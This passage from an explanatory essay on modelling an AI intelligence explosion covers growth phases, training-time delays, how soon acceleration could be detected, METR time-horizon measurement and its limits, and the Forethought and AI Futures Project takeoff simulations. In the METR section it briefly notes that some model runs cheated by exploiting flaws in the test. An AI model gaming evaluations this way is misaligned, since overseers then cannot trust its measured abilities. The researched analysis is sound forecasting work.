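If generation time does have a minimum, Ord expects an explosion to go through several phases. While people do all the research, *A* grows exponentially at its familiar pace. As AI takes over the work, the loop gets shorter and the growth rate climbs, so growth is super-exponential. When the loop can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, but far faster than when people did the research. Finally, *A* levels off as it approaches a ceiling.

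The return to exponential growth assumes that each round improves capability by the same factor. Once generation time reaches its minimum, growth is linear if each round adds a fixed amount instead, and continues to accelerate if the factor keeps increasing. Ord notes that the ceiling might come from the limits of intelligence itself, but could also come much earlier from the type of chip or algorithm, a lack of training data, or some weakness in the AI that began the process.

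Data from the accelerating phase would not show that it was about to end. In the example with a three-month minimum, the first four doublings take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months. At month 45, an analyst could fit the singular curve to this record exactly and would predict infinite speed in three months. Computers would instead double in speed once more over those three months.

An engineer who knew how long the factory needed could have predicted the end of the acceleration. Ord therefore suggests that governments consider requiring leading AI companies to report their current generation times, both for initial training and for later training by trial and error. These figures would show which steps had stopped getting shorter and how close the others were to known limits, though they wouldn't be enough to determine whether a singularity is possible.

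### Training runs as a delay

For software, the most obvious source of delay is training. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, estimated that training a leading model took about three months.

Li and colleagues examine what happens if that time can't fall. They change the standard equation so that today's research labour depends on how good software was a fixed time *D* ago. With any delay, software quality, *A*, stays finite at every date, however high the returns to research effort. If the returns are above 1, the logarithm of *A* eventually grows exponentially. With a delay of three months and the exponents from Chan and colleagues, that logarithm doubles about every 6.4 months. Once growth has settled into that pattern, software that is 100 times better than at the start would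 be 10,000 times better about six months later and 100 million times better about six months after that.

Forethought assumes instead that developers can keep shortening their training runs. Its best guess is that software has to double about five times before software research becomes twice as fast. To double the pace of the whole cycle, developers also have to halve the training time. They can use one doubling of training efficiency to train an equally good model in half the time, instead of a better model in the same time. The pace of progress then doubles every six doublings of software rather than every five, so acceleration takes about 20 percent longer.

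The extra doubling matters more when acceleration would otherwise be faster. With the exponents from Chan and colleagues, the pace doubles every 2.6 doublings of software. Adding one for training makes that 3.6, nearly 40 percent more. The argument also depends on whether a training run can be spread over more chips, because using half the compute saves no time if the steps have to happen in sequence.

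A second calculation by Forethought shows a larger effect. In a simple spreadsheet model, AI takes over research when software is improving about ten times as fast as it was in 2025 and a training run takes 100 days. If developers could apply better algorithms immediately, the modeled software level would reach infinity in about 5 months. If they have to retrain continually, which uses half of their compute, this would take about 16 months, or about 10 months if the initial training run takes 30 days.

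The two calculations differ because the first assumes that companies have been shortening their training runs as progress sped up. In the spreadsheet, automation arrives unexpectedly, while their runs are still long. Retraining would therefore slow a sudden takeoff more than a gradual one.

Forethought's software still reaches infinity because neither calculation sets a minimum training time. If there were a minimum, Li and colleagues' result would apply once training runs reached it. But their result doesn't cover a system with another feedback channel that works immediately. Better prompts, better tools and cheaper ways of running a model all help without a new training run. These improvements could make early takeoff much faster than training times suggest, but they probably couldn't sustain it for long if the model itself stayed the same.

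### How soon could an ideal observer tell?

Even if the standard equation is correct and there are no delays, luck affects when discoveries happen. Li and colleagues calculate how long an observer needs to distinguish real acceleration from a lucky run.

In their random version of the equation, progress comes in separate improvements, each of which multiplies *A* by the same factor. The wait for the next improvement is random and gets shorter on average as *A* rises. They call this a Good process, after I. J. Good. Randomness changes when the singularity happens, but the condition for having one is the same as in the equation without randomness.

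Their ideal observer sees every improvement at the moment it arrives and has to choose between two explanations. Either improvements arrive at a constant average rate, or each one raises the rate by a known percentage. The observer knows the starting rate and when any acceleration would have begun, and makes a single decision after *n* improvements. To keep the chance of error at 5 percent or less whichever explanation is true, the observer needs roughly

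*n* = (12*z*²)^(1/3) / ℓ^(2/3),

where *z* is 1.645, the usual statistical value for a 5 percent error. The quantity ℓ is the rise in the logarithm of the arrival rate per improvement. If each improvement raises *A* by a fraction *h*, ℓ is (λ − β) × log(1 + *h*).

The power of two thirds comes from adding up the evidence from each waiting time. After *k* improvements, the logarithm of the arrival rate has risen by *k*ℓ, and the next waiting time provides evidence roughly proportional to the square of that rise, *k*²ℓ². The total evidence from *n* improvements is therefore roughly proportional to ℓ²*n*³, so the number of improvements needed to reach the required level of evidence is proportional to 1/ℓ^(2/3).

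Li and colleagues illustrate this with the exponents from Chan and colleagues, so λ − β is 0.39. For improvements of 10 percent, log(1.1) is 0.0953 and ℓ is 0.0372. The formula gives

*n* = 3.19 / 0.1114 ≈ 28.6,

or about 29 improvements. At a starting pace of one doubling every 4.5 months, about 1.6 improvements arrive each month, and the average wait for the first is 0.62 months. Each later wait is about 3.6 percent shorter on average than the one before, so infinitely many take 0.62/0.0365, or about 17 months. The first 29 take about 11.2 of those. (These 17 months run to the singularity itself, whereas the 17 months calculated by Chan and colleagues end when progress is ten times faster.)

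The formula is exact only in the limit of very small improvements. Li and colleagues also computed the true minimum, which is 30 improvements and an average of 11.4 months. By then software is already about 17 times better than at the start, improvements are arriving three times as often, and about two thirds of the expected time has passed.

The wait is so long because early waiting times are very weak evidence of whether progress is accelerating. Ten improvements take 6.2 months on average if progress is steady and 5.3 months if it is accelerating, but under steady progress the time typically varies by about two months either way. Thirty improvements take 18.6 months on average if progress is steady and 11.4 if it is accelerating, a gap about twice the typical variation for that many improvements.

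Smaller improvements would make acceleration visible sooner, as the exact results from Li and colleagues show.

| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Average months until the decision | Average months left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10 percent | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

A company that logs thousands of experiments is probably closer to the top of this table than outsiders who see only a few model releases a year. But Li and colleagues warn that the size of an improvement has no direct counterpart in real data, so nobody can say which row applies to AI research.

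A real observer would also know less about the process. If the starting rate is unknown, the calculations suggest but don't prove that the observer needs about 1.6 times as many improvements. For 10 percent improvements, that means about 46, the last of which would arrive almost 14 months into the expected 17. An observer who doesn't know when acceleration began, or who checks for it after every improvement, needs stronger evidence to avoid false alarms. But real observers can also use information that the test leaves out, such as how much research AI is doing and how long each step takes.

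Even correctly deciding that progress is accelerating wouldn't establish that a singularity is coming, because the test compares steady progress with only one form of acceleration. If the arrival rate rose in proportion to log *A* instead, growth would accelerate without ever reaching a singularity, and the observer might well still choose "accelerating".

### The date stays uncertain to the end

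As the singularity approaches in this model, the uncertainty about its date shrinks in absolute terms but not as a share of the time remaining. With 10 percent improvements, the expected time to the singularity is 17.0 months at the start, and the actual time has a 90 percent chance of falling between 13.4 and 21.0 months, with equal chances of falling below or above that range. After 30 improvements, the expected time left is 5.6 months, with a 90 percent range of 4.4 to 6.9. Both ranges run from about 79 to 124 percent of the expected time.

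This happens because each improvement raises all later arrival rates by the same factor. The remaining process is therefore a faster copy of the whole, with the same pattern of random variation on a shorter timescale. This holds even if the observer knows every parameter exactly. Larger improvements widen the range. If each one doubles software quality, the range at the start is 9.7 to 31.9 months, around an average of 19.

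A plan tied to a calendar date would therefore be fragile. Li and colleagues express the time available in terms of the current doubling time. A response that takes 12 months has a 95 percent chance of being ready before the singularity only if it begins while the expected doubling time for software quality is at least 5.6 months. Their illustration starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months, so under its assumptions such a response would have to begin before full automation.

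Uncertainty about the exponents adds to this because it skews the possible waiting times towards long ones. If λ is just above β, acceleration is certain but extremely slow. Li and colleagues show that if values arbitrarily close to this boundary are possible, the average waiting time is infinite. In one illustration, which they don't offer as a forecast, returns to research effort have about a 74 percent chance of being above 1. If they are, the median wait is 17 months, but the wait has a 15 percent chance of exceeding five years. A long period without an obvious explosion would therefore be weaker evidence against one than we would infer from the median alone.

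### Evidence short of proof

Early measurements still provide some evidence. Ord counts it as evidence for an explosion if progress responds more than proportionally to better software, and as evidence against one if it responds less than proportionally. That seems right, since a law that has held over a wide range is more likely to hold a little further than to fail at once. It would also help to know whether the response is getting stronger or weaker, and how much further generation times can fall.

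Evidence also accumulates well before it meets the 5 percent error standard. In the example with 10 percent improvements, if progress really is accelerating, the waiting times for the first ten improvements typically multiply the odds in favour of acceleration by only about 1.2. The waiting times for the first twenty multiply the odds by about 4, and those for the first thirty by about 100. Someone who initially gave acceleration a one in ten chance would typically put it at about one in three after twenty improvements, about three months before the thirtieth was due. That could justify inexpensive precautions, but it would be a poor basis for announcing that an explosion had begun.

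People can have reason for concern without predicting a singularity. Ord points out that AI could make research ten times faster without changing the shape of the growth curve, so that progress followed *A*(10*t*) instead of *A*(*t*). Exponential growth would remain exponential, so a test for acceleration would not detect any after the initial jump in speed. But safety researchers and governments would have a tenth of the usual time to deal with each new capability.

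## Do measures of AI capability keep their meaning during a takeoff?

A correct growth equation can still mislead if the quantity in it stops tracking what people care about. The standard model represents software quality as a single number, *A*, and modellers have to choose its scale. The same progress in AI can look steady on one scale and accelerating on another.

Ord uses chess as an example. Researchers usually rate chess programs in Elo points, which are the logarithm of a more basic quantity, the player's strength. If we ignore draws, the odds that one player beats another equal the ratio of their strengths, and a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. Suppose a program starts level with a fixed opponent and gains 50 points a year.

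| Years | Elo lead | Odds of winning | Share of games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 8 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 16 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 24 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

All three columns describe the same games, but progress is linear in Elo and exponential in the odds, while the share of games won has almost stopped rising. Ord notes that papers sometimes contrast "linear" progress in chess with exponential progress elsewhere, when the only difference may be the scale used.

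The returns to research effort, *r*, also depend on the scale used for *A*. If a modeller replaces *A* with its square, each doubling of the old number becomes two doublings of the new one, so an *r* of 0.9 becomes 1.8. This doesn't change the prospects for an explosion, because the number of automated researchers now grows only with the square root of the new number. The threshold of 1 therefore applies only when research labour is proportional to *A*. That is easiest to justify when *A* measures efficiency, and nobody has a similar rule for converting intelligence into research labour.

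### More copies or better ones

An AI's efficiency is how much work of a given kind it does per unit of compute, while its capability is what kinds of work it can do. The standard model tracks only efficiency, so Ord calls what it predicts a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models efficiency and capability separately and treats capability as the share of research tasks that AI can perform. Better software raises both, but each feeds back into research differently. Higher efficiency acts like adding more automated researchers. Higher capability instead reduces the share of the work that has to wait for people.

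Neither can replace the other. If only efficiency improves, AI labour piles up behind the tasks that people still have to do. If only capability improves, the same amount of AI labour has to cover more tasks, and it can't keep up as ideas get harder to find. With fixed compute and a fixed human staff, an explosion therefore needs two ratios to be above 1:

efficiency returns = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research labour

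capability returns = rate at which the human share of tasks shrinks / [(1 − σ) × growth rate of research labour]

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The harder it is for one task to replace another, the faster the human share has to shrink.

The paper estimates that efficiency has recently grown at a continuous rate of 92 percent a year and research labour at 86 percent, which gives efficiency returns of 1.07. Nobody has a full list of research tasks, so the paper infers capability from the length of task that AI can complete. It estimates that each doubling of that length automates about 60 percent of the remaining human work, and attributes 46 percent of the growth in length to software. With σ at 0.61, capability returns are about 3.5.

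When every input was drawn at random from a range of published estimates, efficiency returns were above 1 in 56 percent of draws, capability returns in 85 percent, and both in 49 percent. The paper warns against reading 49 percent as the probability of an explosion. The more robust result is that efficiency returns were lower than capability returns in 80 percent of draws. A model that merges efficiency and capability into one number can't show which is holding progress back, and the paper concludes that looking at either alone makes an explosion seem too likely.

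The capability estimate of 60 percent is less certain than its distance from the threshold suggests, because it comes from 96 benchmark tasks that people had completed under timed conditions, not from a survey of AI researchers' daily work.

The distinction also explains why a million average researchers may not equal one exceptional one. Suppose a project needs an idea that an exceptional researcher has a 10 percent chance of finding this year, and an average researcher a one in a million chance. A million average researchers working independently would have a 63 percent chance of finding it, which is better than the exceptional researcher's odds. But if the idea requires more understanding than any of them has, their chance is zero. Someone also has to recognise the good idea among a million proposals, which may take judgement they lack.

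Standard models could therefore be wrong in either direction. While AI still lacks some ability that research needs, they overestimate progress because they count extra copies of the AI, which lack it too. Once AI surpasses the best people, they may underestimate progress because they treat a better mind as a larger workforce. Ord calls models of efficiency alone something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. That is reasonable if AI can already do all the research and the model is right about other limits, such as compute for experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* only partly addresses the problem, because it treats better work on a task as equivalent to cheaper work. Its 49 percent figure therefore excludes an explosion driven by superhuman judgement about what to research.

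### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measure of capability is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes with a given success rate, usually 50 percent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organisation calculates it. METR collects self-contained tasks that a program can grade, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals to complete them and averages their successful times, or uses expert estimates where it has no times. An AI then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve that relates its success to the human time. METR (2026) gives a formula for the curve that is equivalent to

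chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *t* is the human time and METR estimates *h* and *b* for each AI. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50 percent horizon. The other number, *b*, determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80 percent horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*b*). If *h* is 12 hours and *b* is 0.6, close to the values for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, the 80 percent horizon is only about 70 minutes.

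The horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, not how long an AI can work unaided. AI usually takes much less time than people on the tasks it completes. An AI also doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every task at its horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

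### Why the horizon can become infinite

Ord compares the time horizon to mean time between failures, an engineering measure that becomes infinite when a machine stops failing. Suppose an AI makes fatal errors at a constant rate *c* per hour of human work. Its chance of completing a task of *t* hours is then *e*^(−*ct*), and its 50 percent horizon is 0.693/*c*. In the next table, the error rate falls by the same amount every month.

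| Month | Errors per hour of human work | 50% horizon | Success on a 10-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 7 hours | 37% |
| 1 | 0.08 | 9 hours | 45% |
| 2 | 0.06 | 12 hours | 55% |
| 3 | 0.04 | 17 hours | 67% |
| 4 | 0.02 | 35 hours | 82% |
| 5 | 0 | infinite | 100% |

The horizon has a singularity at month five, but the only change in the AI then is that it stops making mistakes on tasks of this kind. It could still be poor at learning from experience or at having original ideas, and another AI could solve harder problems with less compute. Physicists use the term "coordinate singularity" for a singularity that exists only because of how they measure something. Ord adds that the horizon is a duration, not a speed, so a very long one wouldn't by itself shorten each round of AI development.

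Thomas Kwa, one of the main creators of the time-horizon measure, writes for METR (2026) that there is a good argument that human-level general AI would have an infinite horizon, so horizons must eventually grow super-exponentially. Some of the expected acceleration therefore comes from the scale itself and would happen even if AI did nothing to speed up research. There is little data on how sharply the growth will accelerate. Kwa notes that in the AI Futures Project's model, changing the parameter that governs this can move the forecast date for automated coding from 2028 to 2050.

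### When the tasks run out

To estimate a horizon, METR needs tasks long enough for the AI to fail often. The January 2026 version of its task set has 228 tasks, of which 31 take eight hours or more. METR (2026) had human times for only five of these 31, and no task was longer than 30 hours. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

When a model's horizon is near the length of the longest tasks in the set, the estimate depends more on the shape of the fitted curve. Alexander Barry of METR took the results for Claude Opus 4.6 and changed every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success. Although this improved the model's record, its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on easy tasks had made the original curve shallow, and a shallow curve stays higher for long tasks. Leaving out the publicly available tasks, about 15 percent of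 the set, reduced the horizon to just over seven hours, mainly because the model had done very well on a few of them. For some models, the result also depends heavily on how METR (2026) scores runs that cheated by exploiting flaws in the test.

In November 2026, METR released *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons double roughly every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase each year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted that growth would fall back towards one doubling every seven months in 2026 or 2027, but the new figures show no such slowdown so far.

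METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

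A reliable doubling time doesn't establish that ability improves steadily, because equal multiples of human time aren't equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks barely get harder for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, after which difficulty rises with length as usual. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. An AI that improved steadily would seem to speed up as its horizon crossed the 2-to-30-minute range and slow down afterwards.

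A further difficulty in a fast takeoff is that timing a person on a task takes as long as the task itself. If AI went from week-long tasks to year-long ones in six months, any timing of a person on a year-long task would be out of date before it was finished. Researchers would have to estimate the times instead, and Barry found that a fifth of METR's existing estimates are off by more than a factor of four.

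### Loss, effective compute and work that is hard to check

Some measures, such as pretraining loss, don't depend on how long tasks take humans. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. It can be measured without graders and improves smoothly, but it can't fall below a floor set by the unpredictability of the text, so progress looks slower as models approach the floor. Suppose the floor is 1.70 and a thousandfold increase in compute halves the distance to it. A new method that reduces loss from 2.00 to 1.85 cuts loss by only 7.5 percent, but that equals the gain from 1,000 times as much compute. Loss is also averaged over all the text, most of which needs no difficult reasoning, and it is measured before the later training that teaches a model to carry out tasks.

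The figure of 1,000 is an example of effective compute, which is the amount of compute that older methods would have needed for the same result. Effective compute fits the standard equations easily, but its value depends on what counts as the same result. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* collects several estimates of yearly efficiency gains. The compute needed to run a model that reaches a fixed score on graduate-level science questions fell about 3.2-fold a year, and pretraining compute for fixed performance fell about 2.7-fold. Gains from new methods that would help equally at any scale were only about 9 percent a year. If research labour grows as the paper assumes, these rates imply efficiency returns of 1.36, 1.15 and 0.10 respectively, so whether the model predicts an explosion again depends on the choice of measure.

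Effective compute is also a poor measure of abilities that older methods could not have produced with any amount of compute. Ord doubts that present methods could succeed at tasks whose answers no program can rate, even with unlimited effective compute. Much recent progress came from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions, and progress may level off on problems without them. Benchmarks tend to hide this weakness. Kwa observes that any task a program can grade can also be used for training, so developers improve their models most on the kind of task that is easiest to include in a benchmark.

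METR's November update included some work that depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to investigate and recognising a good result are central to research, so these failures are more relevant to takeoff than another doubling of the time horizon on coding tasks would be. However, these are only two kinds of task, and models may improve at them quickly once developers find a way to train for them.

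There is a similar gap in ordinary work. METR's *Notes* record that maintainers of software projects would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass a standard benchmark's automatic tests. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch AI tried six models on its own work, and none met its standard for employees, not even the two that lead its index of general capability. An index also hides differences between fields. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports that GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trails it by 164 to 167 in software engineering, so which model is better depends on the weight given to each field.

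Naam (2026) tries to measure the gap between benchmark results and real work in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. At 80 percent success, time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. If the ratio stayed at 33, or about five doublings, real work would lag benchmarks by only 18 months at the current pace. Naam argues that the ratio is growing, which would be a more serious problem for forecasts because the two horizons would then be growing at different rates.

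### What survives a change of scale

One property doesn't depend on choosing between a measure and its logarithm. Ord shows that if *A* reaches infinity at a finite date, its logarithm does so on the same date. Let *B* = log *A* and d*A*/d*t* = *f*(*A*). Then *B* grows at the rate *f*(*A*)/*A*, and a small gain d*B* equals d*A*/*A*. The total time *B* needs to reach infinity is

∫ (d*A*/*A*) / (*f*(*A*)/*A*) = ∫ d*A*/*f*(*A*),

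which is exactly the time *A* needs. Acceleration has no such protection. If *A* grows as *e* raised to the power *t*², its percentage growth rate keeps rising, while log *A* grows as *t*² and its percentage growth rate keeps falling.

The result extends to any two measures that Ord calls similar, meaning that unlimited growth in one implies unlimited growth in the other. Elo and the odds of winning are similar, but the share of games won is not similar to either, because it can't exceed 100 percent. In the same way, a time horizon could become infinite while a broader measure of research ability stayed finite. An analyst looking for singular growth can therefore use either Elo or odds, but still has to choose which abilities to measure. The result is also hard to use, because no finite record of progress can prove that growth is singular.

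Dates are easier to use than capability scales. If AI first outperforms the best research director 20 months after it first matches a good research engineer, the gap is 20 months whichever scale is used to measure ability. People can still disagree about whether AI has reached either milestone, but they don't need to agree on how much ability lies between them.

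## How can a rapid takeoff be modelled directly?

A modeller can start at the takeoff and work out what happens next, instead of extending a curve from the present. This avoids predicting when AI will take over research, but it requires inputs that nobody has observed, such as how much faster research would go if AI did all of it. Modellers have looked for substitutes in surveys, thought experiments and the history of human research.

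### Starting at full automation

The simulation that Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden wrote for Forethought in 2025 begins when a company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. Research labour therefore grows 900-fold at once, while compute stays fixed. The simulation moves forward one doubling of software at a time, and the length of each doubling depends on the one before:

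next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(*p* × (1/*r* − 1)).

Here *p* is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when parallel labour doubles, and *r* is the returns to research effort with compute held fixed. If *r* is above 1, the exponent is negative and each doubling takes less time than the last, as in the standard model. Unlike in the standard model, *r* falls by a fixed amount after every doubling and reaches zero at a ceiling where software can't improve any further, so every explosion in this simulation eventually ends.

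Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times, drawing four inputs at random from these ranges:

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research effort at the start (*r*) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Effect of parallel labour (*p*) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |

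With the middle values, *r* falls by about 0.11 for each tenfold gain in effective compute and drops below 1 after a roughly 70-fold gain. Progress speeds up until then and slows down afterwards.

The initial speed-up comes partly from a survey of five AI researchers, who guessed that such a workforce would make AI progress 2 to 20 times faster. Their average guess was 5, which implies a speed-up of 10 for software if software accounts for half of all progress. A simple equation gives 15, because thinking 30 times as fast multiplies the pace by 5.5 and having 30 times as many researchers multiplies it by 2.8. Davidson and Houlden settled on 8, since weaker AI would already have made some easy improvements. For *r*, they started with an estimate of 1.4 from computer vision, raised it to 4 to include smarter models and improvements after the main training run, then cut it to 1.2 to account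 for fixed compute and ideas running out.

The results are measured in years of AI progress at recent rates. Since half of that progress came from more compute, three years of progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software improvements. The last column of the table shows a separate calculation of how much progress the same range of initial speed-ups would give if the pace never changed after the first day.

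| Outcome | Forethought's probability | Probability if the initial pace never changed |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years of progress in 1 year | 57% | 60% |
| At least 10 years in 1 year | 18% | 17% |
| At least 3 years in 4 months | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years in 4 months | 12% | 0% |

Over a full year, the feedback loop barely changes the odds, because the runs that accelerate and the runs that slow down roughly cancel out. Forethought's headline figures of about 60 and 20 percent are therefore very close to what the guesses about the initial speed-up alone would give. Feedback matters much more for the extreme outcomes in the last two rows.

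The simulation also inherits the practice of counting better AI as more researchers. Davidson accepts that perhaps no number of average researchers could equal a genius. The simulation converts each small gain in ability into an equally useful number of extra copies, then assumes that adding copies never becomes less useful. Davidson hopes these two unrealistic assumptions roughly cancel out. They would if each further step in ability were as useful as the last, but the evidence for that comes from differences between human researchers.

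### The charge of false precision

Critics objected most sharply to the ceiling on software. Forethought assumes that the first AI able to automate research takes about 10²⁸ operations to train. A human lifetime of learning takes perhaps 10²⁴, so matching human efficiency would be a gain of about 10⁴, with an uncertainty range of 10² to 10⁶. Forethought then multiplies this by a further 10⁴ to 10¹⁰ for possible improvements on the brain, such as better training data, direct communication between copies and better learning algorithms.

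One critic asked why "fundamental improvements" to the brain's learning algorithm should yield a 3- to 30-fold gain instead of a 300-fold or 3 million-fold one, when known physical limits hardly constrain the answer. The critic did not object to sharing crude guesses, but worried that casual readers would assume the paper had much more evidence behind it than it did, because it was long, used equations and random sampling, and was announced as showing "exactly" how dramatic the explosion would be.

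Davidson replied that the model is only four lines long and the paper is long because it estimates each input in several ways. Writing down the mathematics lets other people see and change the assumptions, and leaving out the random sampling would only have hidden what the guesses imply. But Davidson agreed that the ceiling was especially speculative and that a much wider range would be reasonable. Davidson also dropped the word "exactly" and added more warnings.

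Davidson also reran the simulation after raising the top of the range for how far AI could surpass the brain from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁶. The chance of three years of progress in one year hardly changed. The chance of ten years in one rose from around 15 percent to about 25 percent, and the chance of 15 years within four months rose from almost nothing to about 10 percent. So the critic is right about the largest explosions, because their probability depends on a number nobody knows how to estimate. The chance of three years in one depends little on that number, but it does depend on the guesses about the initial speed-up.

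### Dividing human years by a speed-up

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), published alongside the AI Futures Project's detailed scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, relies less on growth equations. It splits takeoff into stages between four milestones. A superhuman coder can do any coding in AI research as well as a company's best engineer, but much faster and more cheaply. A superhuman AI researcher can do the same for all of AI research. A superintelligent AI researcher is twice as far above the best human researcher as that person is above the company's median researcher. Artificial superintelligence exceeds the best people by about the same margin in every kind of mental work.

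For each stage, they estimated how long the company's human staff would need with the same chips and no AI help, then divided by how much AI would speed up the work. If people would need three years and AI makes research five times faster, the stage takes 0.6 years. The division is valid because both numbers describe the same research, with the same easy ideas left to find.

The speed-up also rises during each stage as the AI improves. The table below uses their central estimates and assumes that the speed-up grows by a constant percentage with each year's worth of human progress.

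| Stage | Years for people alone | Speed-up from AI | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman researcher | 4 | 5 to 25 | 4.8 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent researcher | 19 | 25 to 250 | 3.6 months |
| Superintelligent researcher to superintelligence | 95 | 250 to 2,000 | 1.9 months |

In total, 118 years of human research takes a little over ten months. Kokotajlo and Lifland get a median of about a year because they drew the inputs from ranges. For the last stage, the 80 percent interval for the time people would need runs from 2.4 years to a million years. At the speed-ups in the table, that becomes a day and a half to about 1,700 years. Such a wide interval is an honest statement of uncertainty, but it gives almost no information about how long the last stage would take.

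The estimates for the first stage come from imagining what a superhuman coder might still lack as a researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15 percent chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher. Otherwise, they expect people to need years but not decades to close the gap, partly because game-playing AI overcame similar obstacles within about a decade. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* describes this as educated guesswork. It notes that for the second stage, they estimated how much effort separates a median researcher from a superhuman one, then assumed that the next stage would take about twice as many doublings of total effort.

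In episode 50 of AXRP (2026), a podcast about AI safety research, Lifland said the method's biggest weakness was that it is hard to know how to ask people about these human-only years. Nobody will ever observe these years, because no company will build a superhuman coder and then do its research without it. Any estimate of them is a judgement about how quickly human researchers would solve problems that people have not yet encountered.

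### Adding research taste

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) replaced most of those guesses with a feedback loop. It separates coding, which includes setting up and running experiments, from research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. Fixed compute soon limits the gains from coding, and Lifland recalls that even unlimited coding ability makes research only about 15 times faster in the model. Taste has a larger effect because doubling it doubles the value of every experiment.

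Suppose a tenfold improvement in software raises research effort by a factor of 10^*M* through better taste, and another tenfold improvement requires total past effort to grow by a factor of 10^β. With coding and compute held fixed, progress accelerates if *M* exceeds β. This β has the same meaning as in the standard model when λ is 1, so the condition is the familiar one with taste replacing the number of researchers. Each doubling of research speed takes 2^(β/*M* − 1) times as long as the one before.

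The AI Futures Project estimates *M* from a survey on how much the best researchers' taste exceeds the median researcher's, and from how quickly AI has moved through the human range on other tasks. With Lifland's central values, *M*/β is about 0.8 and each doubling takes 20 percent longer than the last. In the *AI 2027* forecast, *M*/β was about 2 and each doubling took about 30 percent less time than the last. The older forecast assumed much stronger feedback, mainly because it implied that AI's taste would improve faster. But doublings still get shorter in 38 percent of the new model's runs, and in 17 percent they shorten at least as fast as in the older forecast.

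Takeoff can still be fast when the central value is below the threshold, because the full model also includes better coding and a growing supply of chips. Lifland told AXRP that the median time from automated coding to superintelligence was about two years, with perhaps a 20% chance that it would take more than ten years.

Building the new model also exposed a mistake in how *AI 2027* had forecast the date of the superhuman coder. The old calculation assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research, software would improve twice as fast for as long as that AI was in use. But faster research would also use up the easy ideas sooner. Lifland gives the extreme example of an AI that does research a million times faster than people but works on software already near its limits. It would make very little progress, although the same AI would transform research today. Correcting this mistake and lowering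 the estimated benefit from early AI made the median date about two years later.

New data have so far changed the dates in this model much more than the speed of takeoff. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of new measurements of time horizons. Kokotajlo's takeoff parameters changed only slightly. This is to be expected, because time horizons are evidence of how soon AI might take over coding but provide very little evidence of how quickly its research taste would improve afterwards. Kokotajlo had written in December that disagreements about how to model takeoff mattered more at that stage than evidence about the parameters.

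### Linking software to the rest of the economy

The models above treat software research as mostly or entirely self-contained. If its returns are too low, progress slows unless somebody supplies more chips. Davidson and colleagues instead connect several research sectors, so that the others can strengthen a weak loop in one. Automation creates a technological loop, in which progress in one sector helps research in another, and an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth is explosive if the two loops together outweigh the diminishing returns to ideas.

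A simplified version with two sectors shows how this works. Suppose AI does all software research, and AI labour is proportional to software efficiency, chip performance and the number of chips. Suppose also that a 1 percent increase in AI labour raises research effort on chips by *a* percent, and that each 1 percent improvement in software or chips earns enough money to buy *e* percent more chips. Growth is then explosive if

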